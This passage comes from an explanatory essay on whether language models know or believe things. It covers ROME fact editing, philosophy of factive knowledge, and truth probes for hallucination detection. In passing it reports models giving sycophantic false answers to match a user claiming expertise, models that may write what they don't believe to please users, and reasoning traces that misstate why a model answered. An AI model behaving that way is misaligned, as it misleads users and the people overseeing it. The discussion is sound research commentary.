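Meng and colleagues therefore tested whether each edit worked for the original wording, whether it worked for other wordings, and whether it left the model's answers about similar subjects unchanged. The table shows their results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. In the table, "fine-tuning" means ordinary further training on the new claim.

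| | New answer beats the old one, original wording | New answer beats the old one, other wordings | Old answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These percentages come from comparing only two answers, so a success doesn't mean that the new answer was the most probable of all. The first row shows that, before any editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in more than a fifth of cases.

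ROME's edits affected more than the sentence the researchers had changed. After they edited the model to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. So the new association influenced related text about Curie, much as an ordinary one would, and led to further false claims that the researchers hadn't inserted.

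The edits worked in only one direction. If researchers edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, they need a separate edit to change its answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark. A person who came to believe the Space Needle was in Paris would normally stop naming it as a Seattle landmark. This may be a reason to say that a model has associations rather than beliefs, though people's beliefs aren't always consistent either.

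### What an edit shows

An edited model must reach "Paris" largely by the same process it used to reach "Seattle", because ROME changes only one matrix and leaves the components after it unchanged. Attention still has to bring that matrix's output to the last position, and the later layers still have to turn it into a word.

But the new value may not resemble anything that training would have produced. Meng and colleagues chose it because it made the model output "Paris", and a strong enough signal might do this in an unusual way. The edit's success shows only that the model's normal machinery can turn an inserted false association into an answer. To show that the two processes match closely, researchers would also have to trace the edited answers and compare them with correct ones.

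Successful edits also may not reveal where a model kept the original fact. Geva and colleagues report that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that researchers can change a fact by editing weights in places other than those where tracing suggests the model stores it. The paper used ROME among other methods and, like Meng and colleagues, always asked for a false answer. Similarly, you can send a letter to the wrong house by changing the sender's address book or by writing over the envelope, but neither shows where the sender got the original address.

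Meng and colleagues had partly answered this by conjecturing that any one of the middle MLPs could hold a given fact. They also reported that edits carried over best to new wordings when they targeted the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, as their tracing had suggested. But if an edit works in many places, its success in one of them is only weak evidence that the fact is stored there. The method isn't limited to the architecture they studied, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several sets of weights in Mamba, a language model with a different design.

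ROME works the same way whether or not the claim it inserts is true, and this matters more for the meaning of "know" than the exact location does. If Ben Cole became mayor of Larkford on Tuesday, an edit that makes a model name him as mayor would insert a falsehood on Monday and correct one on Wednesday, but the model would reach the answer by the same process on both days.

### Can "know" literally be non-factive?

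People sometimes say that somebody knew something false. In *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, Buckwalter (2014) ran five experiments to test whether they mean it literally. He gave participants such sentences and asked them to choose a paraphrase.

One item in the materials for *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection* begins "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" and then says that two Australian doctors proved that bacteria cause them. Participants chose whether the first part meant that everyone thought they knew or that everyone really did know. In another item, Dr. Scully tells a colleague that she knows which species a crab belongs to, but she has the wrong species. Other versions replace "know" with "learned", "realized" or "believe". The version with "believe" is a useful comparison because a person with a false belief really does believe it.

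Buckwalter concluded that the non-factive uses aren't literal. He explained them as protagonist projection, in which a speaker describes events from the point of view of someone in the story. For example, a friend may say that Jan, who was badly hurt on a trip but survived, "realized she was going to die out there". The friend is describing how things seemed to Jan at the time.

This is good evidence that a sentence like the one about ulcers doesn't refute the truth requirement. It is weaker evidence about ordinary usage as a whole, because the participants had only two paraphrases to choose from. Bricker cites more recent experiments in which many people, including academics outside philosophy, were willing to say that somebody knew a falsehood, even after the researchers controlled for non-literal uses. Buckwalter and Turri later argued that people can know approximations that are strictly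 false, so someone can reject the ulcer example without holding that whatever is known must always be strictly true.

Allan Hazlett's defence of non-factive knowledge doesn't depend on the ulcer sentence being typical. In *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge*, Hazlett (2012) says speakers normally take for granted that what somebody "knows" is true, but can cancel that assumption. He argues that this feature of the word doesn't support the philosophical claim that knowledge requires truth. Turri (2011) explains in *Mythology of the Factive* that Hazlett also concluded that epistemologists shouldn't concern themselves with the ordinary concept of knowledge.

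Protagonist projection doesn't fit the interpretability papers very well. When Meng and colleagues call the claim about Paris a knowledge tuple, they are using a technical term, not describing Seattle from GPT-2's point of view. The term's meaning doesn't depend on a survey of ordinary speakers. The sociologists who count accepted falsehoods as knowledge also use the word technically. The philosopher Martin Kusch argues that their usage serves a theoretical purpose, and calls the demand that they stop "a misplaced attempt at linguistic legislating". Interpretability researchers could make the same defense, since the process they want to explain produces both true and false answers.

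If researchers define "knowledge" to include false information, they can use the word literally in that non-factive sense. But readers may forget the definition. When they read that researchers have found "knowledge" in a model's weights, they may conclude that the model is right about something, which the experiment may not have tested.

One remedy is to replace "knows" with "encodes" or "recalls". But "recall that", like "know that", sounds as if what follows must be true. "Recall" is neutral only with a different object, as in "the model recalls an association between the Space Needle and Paris". Beckmann's "feature recall" works this way.

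"Encodes" is better in this respect because what a system encodes need not be true, although "encodes the *fact* that" still implies truth. But the word means only that something is in the model, not that the model used it to produce a particular answer. Researchers also disagree about how to test for encoding. Calderon and colleagues define it by a model's answers, while others look for it in the activations.

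A researcher who means the internal process can say that the weights link the Space Needle to Paris and that the model used that link to answer in this run. Either claim could be wrong, but researchers can check both without knowing where the Space Needle is.

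## Whether language models have beliefs

If language models have no beliefs, they know nothing in the traditional sense, because knowing something in that sense requires believing it. "The model knows that Budapest is the capital of Hungary" would be false even if the model's answers were true, well supported and consistent. Stich's hybrid view has the same consequence, because a model without beliefs would lack the internal part of knowing. Such a model would not know anything even in the lightweight sense of "know", which still requires true belief.

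Williamson explains belief in terms of knowledge instead of the reverse, but he still holds that anyone who knows something believes it. There are a few ways to avoid this requirement. Radford thought Albert knew the year of the queen's death without believing it, Paul requires only instrumental beliefs, and interpretability researchers often use "knowledge" for an internal process. Anyone else who says a model knows something has to say that it believes something.

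### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the problem into two questions, whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are fairly confident that models have such internal states, but they leave the question about dispositions open.

On representation, they collect five conditions from rival philosophical theories and argue that models meet them all:

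- The state carries information about what it represents.
- It helps to cause what the system does.
- The system reasons with such states roughly as people reason with beliefs.
- Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.
- A process of selection, such as evolution, shaped the states for this job.

Othello-GPT illustrates the first two. Probes read the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might recover just the list of moves and work out the board from that, in which case only the probe would represent the board. Researchers ruled this out by editing the activations, which changed the model's predicted moves. The same test works for ordinary language. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If editing the activations that seem to represent the plural makes "apple" the more likely word,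 the model was using those activations.

For the fourth condition, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and gave it examples of how to describe the 1's position. After seeing only examples from the north and east, the model could also describe positions to the south and west. It also succeeded on rotated grids, where the usual direction words no longer fitted. This suggests that the model had learned how the directions relate to one another, not just how to use each word separately.

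Training selects for weights that reduce prediction errors, much as evolution selects for useful traits. Unlike genetic mutation, training doesn't change weights at random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters.

They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of these conditions to some degree. Representing something is therefore much easier than believing it. On nearly every theory, a belief must also combine with desires to guide its owner's actions, so they ask about action as well.

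### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretivism, or interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, regardless of its internal workings. Beliefs and desires are attributed together, and Robert Stalnaker defines each in terms of the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. For example, a man who takes an umbrella believes that it will rain, given that he wants to stay dry.

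Software agents give interpretivists their best examples. A coding agent breaks a task into steps, edits several files, runs tests and revises its plan when a test fails. We naturally explain this by saying that the agent believes the error is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without any memory of the last, and several influences (two stages of training, the developer's instructions and the user's) shape the behaviour with no clear order of priority. The lack of memory seems the least serious, because a woman with amnesia who forgets each day overnight still has beliefs during the day. The mixture of influences matters more, because if an agent has no coherent set of goals, Stalnaker's definitions do not clearly determine what it believes.

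Another argument for interpretivism is based on the names that models sometimes coin for things they have just made, such as part of a picture drawn with keyboard characters. Millière and Buckner report that Lederman and Mahowald think most of what models write gets its meaning from text that people wrote. A new name can't get its meaning this way, because nobody has used it before. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may intend the name to refer to that part of the picture, if attributing beliefs and intentions to the model is the most manageable way to explain what it does.

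### Answers that change with the wording

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A model's answer can change when the question is worded slightly differently or when the model is told to play a role. A model told to answer as a medieval astronomer may write that the Sun goes round the Earth, although it would otherwise write that the Earth goes round the Sun. A belief should guide behaviour across many situations, and it isn't obvious that anything in the model does this.

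One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess, for example, wants to win and has no interest in a poem discussed in another conversation. On this view, the beliefs belong to the agents rather than to the model. A benchmark with a thousand questions, each in its own conversation, would test a thousand agents once each, and its score wouldn't measure what any of them believed in general.

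Alternatively, the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes write what it doesn't believe. People do this when they act or flatter. But if those who think the model has beliefs explain every inconsistency as a lie, they can't test their claim by asking it questions, and they need evidence from inside the model.

David Chalmers gives a more modest reply in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. People give plenty of wrong answers too, and a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer seems to have a false belief. If its answer changes with the prompt, it may have no settled belief on that subject. Chalmers compares this to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. This seems the best of the three replies, because it allows that a model can believe Budapest is the capital of Hungary and have no definite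 belief about whether mammals lay eggs.

It might help to speak of degrees of belief, but these are hard to measure in a model. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's argument that all three usual methods are unreliable. A model's stated confidence is a product of random text generation. Asking a question many times and counting the answers gives a result that depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen. Suppose a model answers "Okayama" 80% of the time and "Kyoto" 20% of the time at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature raises the share of "Okayama" to 94%, and doubling it lowers the share to 67%, although the weights haven't changed. The third method reads the probabilities directly, but they are probabilities of words. "Okayama" might be an unlikely next word only because the model was about to write "the city of Okayama".

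### Whether models only continue text

Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and as a by-product they came to track the truth about at least some things. Similarly, a system that represents some physics can more easily predict the next word of a physics textbook. Millière and Buckner call the mistake the "redescription fallacy", and add that developers train chatbots further after the prediction stage. Chalmers points out that this later training rewards true answers, though imperfectly.

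These replies show that a model trained on prediction could have beliefs, but not that any model does, since beliefs may never develop even if they would help with prediction.

The philosopher Grace Helton's argument about belief in general gives a different reason for doubt. She holds that a subject ought to give up any belief when faced with strong contrary evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they can't, so a state the subject can't revise isn't a belief. A model's weights are fixed after training, so whatever they store about the mayor of Larkford can't change in light of new evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still respond to evidence within a conversation. If the prompt includes a report that Ben Cole has taken office, the model can name him as mayor from then on.

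They accept that Helton's argument might leave a model with active beliefs, carried by its activations, but no stored ones. That would be awkward for claims about what models know. People know the capital of Hungary even while asleep, and researchers who say a model knows it don't usually mean only while it is processing a sentence about Hungary.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Researchers can find out how strongly people believe something by paying them for accurate forecasts. In one scheme, a person states a degree of belief $x$ in a claim and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure expects to earn 79 cents by saying so, 75 cents by saying 50%, and 70 cents by claiming certainty, so they expect to earn the most by stating their real degree of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model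 can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain.

They therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the model marks sentences as true or false (or as more or less likely) and uses the marks to decide what to write. They give four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

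- **Accuracy.** The marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** The marks are consistent. If "Paris is in France" counts as true, "Paris is not in France" counts as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference. The marks also extend to combinations, such as two claims joined by "and".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
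- **Use.** The marks guide what the model writes.

A representation can do well on one standard, such as accuracy, and badly on another, such as coherence. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Whatever the probes had found was accurate on the original sentences but not coherent. It may have been a feature that usually accompanies truth in short positive statements. The model might still have had beliefs that these probes missed.

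Coherence is also too weak a test by itself. Researchers can apply it without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Properties other than truth are about as consistent, though, so a probe that detected what most Westerners believe could pass the test without detecting what the model believes.

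Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Large models did well on accuracy, and probes trained on varied data found directions in the activations that marked truth consistently across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. To test use, they shifted the activations along these directions, which reliably changed the models' behaviour. This shows that later parts of a model respond to the shift, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on the same direction without intervention. Researchers could check this by removing the direction and seeing what the model can no longer do.

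A model may read that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and then answer correctly about both Anna's belief and the cup. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that three models hold the colour in the same kind of internal slot whether the question concerns Anna's belief or reality, and that a separate mechanism selects which colour the question calls for. When the researchers swapped the slot's contents from one kind of question to the other, the answer moved 87–95% of the way towards the swapped-in colour. So finding "blue" in the slot wouldn't show that the model takes the cup to be blue. Researchers would also have to find out what the model does with that information.

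### Does the accuracy standard bring the world back in?

Accuracy is an odd requirement for an internal state. Two worlds could have libraries with identical text, even if most of the books in one world were a hoax. Models trained on the two libraries could end up with identical weights, and the same representation would meet the accuracy standard in one world and fail it in the other. If a representation has to be accurate to count as a belief, only one of these models has beliefs, and belief depends partly on the world outside the model, as knowledge does on Stich's view.

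Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, a standard the hoaxed model might well meet. They found accuracy more useful because it is easier to test and because true beliefs explain a model's success in a way that merely reasonable ones don't. They allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on specially prepared text. They also call the focus on true beliefs a pragmatic starting point, and say researchers could later use the same method to look for false ones.

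This suggests that accuracy is better understood as a way of finding beliefs than as part of what a belief is. A linguist learning an unfamiliar language might work out which word means "rain" by noting what people say in wet weather. She relies on their usually being right, but a man who says the word when a neighbour's hose hits his window still believes that it is raining. Davidson thought we couldn't make sense of people's beliefs unless most of them were true, but even he accepted that any particular belief could be false. Knowledge is different, because a person can't know something false. When Ben Cole replaces Ana Ruiz as mayor, a model that still believes she is mayor no longer knows it.

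### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes "propositional interpretability", which means explaining AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be so. This requires identifying the proposition a system represents as well as the concepts that are active, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". It also requires identifying the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents a group being refused loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

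His long-term aim is thought logging, in which a program lists another system's attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. David Lewis had posed a similar puzzle, which was how to work out all the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. For a language model, researchers have most of the facts they would need to begin, including the weights and activations.

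Like Beckmann, Chalmers places stored attitudes in the weights and active ones in the activations. A log of stored beliefs might never end, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and any other claim could follow the "or". Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes, or letting researchers search for the attitudes they care about.

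No current method comes close to this. Causal tracing handles one fact at a time, and probes need training examples already known to be true or false. The steps a reasoning model writes before its answer often don't accurately reflect why it gave that answer, so they aren't a reliable log.

The Twin Earth thought experiment suggests externalism, the view that what a system believes depends on its surroundings. If externalism is true, a program that reads only weights and activations can't log the system's beliefs. Chalmers offers three responses. Researchers could give the program facts about the surroundings, though it is hard to know in advance which facts it needs. They could log only narrow content, which depends on nothing outside the system. Or they could replace words like "water" with descriptions like "the clear liquid around here". He thinks this replacement would lose little explanatory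 power.

Narrow content would help an engineer predict what a model will do, but a log of that content would not show whether its entries were true. The log would contain the same line about the mayor of Larkford on Monday and Wednesday, even if that line had become false in between. A perfect log could therefore list everything a model believes, in the narrow sense, without showing what it knows about the outside world.

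Chalmers also wants to avoid arguing over whether AI systems have minds. He speaks of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it represents the room as 60 degrees and aims for 70. This lets the research go ahead without settling whether models have the kind of belief that knowledge requires. If the thermostat's state counted as that kind of belief, an accurate thermostat might know the temperature, which few defenders of the traditional account would accept.

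### Different beliefs that fit the same evidence

A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, objects that there may be no single correct log to recover. W. V. Quine and Davidson first raised this problem about people. Suppose an agent asked to find a lease opens the Archive folder first. It may believe the lease is there and want to find it, or it may believe the lease is in Legal and want to waste time. An interpreter can make either account fit whatever the agent does next by adjusting the beliefs and desires together, so the log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

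Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, accepts that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, and concludes that we need a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. If the agent has just read a message saying that the lease is in Archive, it ought to believe that the lease is there, so the first account is better. But according to the abstract, several incompatible accounts may still satisfy every such constraint, even ideal rationality, so we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints.

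Chalmers expects a good theory to supplement interpretivism by considering what normally causes an internal state and what that state does. Researchers could check whether the message produced the state that sends the agent to Archive, and whether changing that state sends it to Legal. These checks would rule out many strange accounts, though perhaps not all. If the agent believed the lease was in Archive on one remaining account but only supposed so on another, the evidence wouldn't settle whether it had the belief that knowledge requires.

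## Whether true and false answers differ internally

If language models have beliefs, some are false, and it would be useful to identify those by looking inside the model. Many researchers have thought this possible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models could estimate fairly accurately whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, according to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026). Both uses of "know" in the 2022 title are factive if we take them literally, so a model knows that it knows the capital of Hungary only if it is right about the capital and right that it knows it.

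A common test of this ability is P(True). Researchers show a model an answer it has given, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability that the next word is "True". They can also ask the model how confident it is, but this works less well. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models usually stated lower confidence in false answers than in correct ones, but their confidence in false answers was often still high, and for one model the gap almost disappeared. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that stated confidence, at least in the models and task it covers, separates only plausible from implausible output, and that a probe can detect errors that stated confidence misses.

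### Early truth probes

Other researchers looked in the activations for a signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) traces this work to two papers from 2023, one by Azaria and Mitchell and one by Collin Burns and colleagues. Azaria and Mitchell's probes later failed on negated sentences. Burns and colleagues found such a signal without using labels for which statements were true.

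Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that a simple probe works about as well as a trained one. It averages the hidden states for a set of true statements, does the same for false ones, and takes the direction from the false average to the true one. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would affect a new statement's score. Marks and Tegmark also found that changing hidden states along this direction affected what the model did.

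Nobody trains a model to mark statements as true, so it is not obvious why it would have an internal direction that does so. One explanation, which *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) attributes to Joshi and colleagues, is that some of the people who wrote the training data were more truthful than others. A model can predict the next word better if it tracks which kind of author it is imitating. If this is right, the probes detect truth only indirectly, by detecting the kind of author.

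Scores for truth probes also depend heavily on the test. Researchers usually report an AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reached at least 0.998 on 400 items such as "The capital of France is" followed by either "Paris" or "Berlin". But a model that has learned the capital of France would hardly ever write "Berlin", so this result is weak evidence that probes can detect the mistakes models actually make.

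### Misconceptions and larger models

A harder test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on it, using probes that separated correct answers from incorrect ones with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. P(True) did much worse, as did semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary. We should expect this if a model repeats a misconception confidently and consistently. On ordinary questions, the probes did no better than these methods.

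This is some of the best evidence that models process falsehoods differently inside even when their output shows no doubt. But Cho and colleagues supplied the answers, so the models were processing misconceptions rather than producing them. Probes trained on one set of questions also scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on another, although training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, still reached 0.80 on TruthfulQA. So weak a model is unlikely to distinguish popular myths from facts, so part of the score may come from how people word true and false answers. Cho and colleagues did check that length and some other surface features couldn't explain their results.

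Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote or collected five types of statements, whose truth depended on definition, observation, logic, fiction or ethics. Probes trained on one type scored above 0.95 on that type and also worked well on the other four.

That success extends to fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. This sentence and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" both agree with what the relevant texts say, which is a likely candidate for what they share. They can't both describe the real world, because Frodo never existed.

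The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model changes its answer to match that of a user who claims to be an expert. Training on every kind of example produced a probe that worked on all of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training misses it. But changing activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while changing them along directions specific to one type of statement made the model more confident in correct answers. The model may therefore contain a general sign of truth that it doesn't use to produce true answers, which would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

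### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a false answer that a model gives as if it were true. Cheang and colleagues suspected that hallucinations arise in different ways and that probes detect only some of them. They used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to write 12,293 prompts to be completed with a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each completed all the prompts and got fewer than three in ten right.

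For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(P_i+Q_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability of token $i$ before blocking and $Q_i$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is 0 if no probabilities change. Suppose a model chooses between "Chicago" and one other city, and initially gives "Chicago" a probability of 90%. If blocking the name reduces this to 20%, the divergence is about 0.28. If blocking reduces it only to 80%, the divergence is about 0.01.

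Cheang and colleagues set their threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They called wrong answers above the threshold associated hallucinations, because these depended strongly on what the model had learned about the person. They called all other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
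| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

The paper's example of an associated hallucination is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together in training data, so the model links them strongly. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, which is an unassociated hallucination. These examples are only illustrations, since none of the 12,293 prompts asked for a city.

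The paper also gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct answer that relies on the same link. But he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago. The example is therefore an associated error, and it shows that people make such errors too.

The models produced associated hallucinations much as they produced correct answers, but the three-step recall process mattered less for unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25 of the Llama model, the hidden states at the last position had spread out for correct answers and associated hallucinations, with an average similarity of about 0.2 within each group. The states for unassociated hallucinations stayed closer together, at about 0.5, probably because they contained little besides the wording that all the prompts shared.

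Cheang and colleagues also divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations, and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. For the most popular group, 52% were correct and 14% were associated hallucinations. Associated hallucinations are therefore most common for the subjects that users are most likely to ask about.

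### What an AUROC of 0.69 means

Cheang and colleagues then tested five ways of detecting hallucinations. Three were probes on different parts of the model's internal state. The fourth used only the probability of the answer, and the fifth used only the popularity of the person. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of hallucination from correct answers.

| What the detector uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
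|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the last position to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

An AUROC of 0.69 means that, given 100 pairs of answers from the Llama model, each with a correct answer and an associated hallucination, the best probe would correctly identify the hallucination in about 69. Tossing a coin would get about 50 right. With unassociated hallucinations, the best probe would get about 93 right.

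A detector usually scores one answer at a time, so it needs a cut-off for flagging answers as false. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe caught 60% of associated hallucinations but wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

Counting page views (the last row) requires no access to the model, yet for unassociated hallucinations it scored 0.87 on Llama, not far below the probes' 0.91 to 0.93. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be how well known the person is, or how much the model has learned about them.

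Sampling several answers didn't solve the problem either, because a model that has learned a strong false association tends to repeat it. For Llama, measuring agreement among five answers to each of several hundred prompts gave an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations but only 0.62 for associated ones.

### Training models to refuse

Developers can train a model to say that it doesn't know instead of giving a false answer. This works on new questions only if the false answers share something the model can learn to respond to. Cheang and colleagues therefore trained one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations, and another to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated ones. They also trained both copies to keep giving 1,000 correct answers.

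On new prompts of the kind each had been trained to refuse, the first copy refused 82% of the time and the second only 33%. The first copy also refused 28% of the prompts that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those that the original model had answered correctly, so it barely distinguished these false answers from true ones. It seems to have learned to refuse when it had little relevant information, rather than when its answer would be wrong.

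### How far the labels decide the result

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. This result follows partly from how they sorted the answers. They defined associated hallucinations as those that depend strongly on the subject, as correct recall typically does, so it isn't surprising that the two look alike in that respect.

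The researchers acknowledge this for their attention measurements, but regard their tests on the hidden states at the name and at the last position as independent evidence. I think this evidence is only partly independent, because an answer that changes a lot when nothing from the name can reach the last position will probably also change a lot when the name itself is corrupted.

The low AUROCs are more convincing because the labels don't guarantee them. The probes found little difference between associated hallucinations and correct answers, even though the two could have depended equally strongly on the subject and still differed in some other way that a probe could detect.

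The threshold might even have made the probes look better than they were. Every associated hallucination has a divergence above the average for correct answers, so as a group they depend on the subject more strongly than correct answers do. A probe could score somewhat above 0.5 by detecting this difference alone, without detecting anything about truth. The researchers also didn't apply the threshold to the correct answers, some of which must fall below it. A fairer comparison would match correct and false answers that depend equally on the subject.

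Cheang and colleagues tested two small models on prompts that call for a name or a date in a few words. They didn't test long answers, commercial models or models that reason step by step before answering. They also didn't test whether the two models could report their own uncertainty.

Other work supports the idea that hallucinations differ from one another. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) found different internal patterns for errors on TruthfulQA and errors on ordinary factual questions. During errors on the ordinary questions, the parts of the model that retrieve facts were still active but worked together less well. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a probe that has a third class, besides true and false, for statements the model has no knowledge about. The third class would help with Brenda Johnston, but not with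 Obama, about whom a model has learned a great deal.

### Larger models and reasoning models

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Llama 3 70B and two reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, using answers the models had generated themselves. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary probes scored between 0.70 and 0.89 on four sets of questions, while P(True) scored between 0.50 and 0.56. A method that adjusts how strongly the answer draws on the question raised the probes' scores to between 0.79 and 0.94.

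These results are clearly better than Cheang and colleagues' results for associated hallucinations, but the two studies don't contradict each other. Each score here covers all of a model's errors, and if most of those are unassociated, a probe can do well overall while missing the associated ones.

Luo and colleagues also tried to find out where the signal comes from. They blocked attention from the important words in the question and checked whether the probe's output changed. For some answers it did, which suggests that the signal depended on the link between question and answer. For others it didn't, and it hardly changed even when they removed the whole question, so the probe must have relied on the answer alone.

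The verdicts that depended on the question tended to involve well-known subjects, and the models answered those questions more accurately. This fits Cheang and colleagues' view that recall plays a large part in what probes detect. But Luo and colleagues used different categories, so their work doesn't show whether associated errors are easier to detect in larger or reasoning models.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks, and that the instructions in the prompt also affect them. A probe may therefore fail on a new task even if the model represents truth in some other way for that task.

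### Another model's activations

If a model has private information about whether its answers are right, its activations should predict its errors better than another model's activations do. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by training probes on one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer the same question correctly. They used three models of similar size, five sets of questions, and activations from before the model answered.

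On the full question sets, another model's activations usually predicted whether a model's answer was right as well as the model's own activations did. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so signs that a question is hard for one model usually apply to another.

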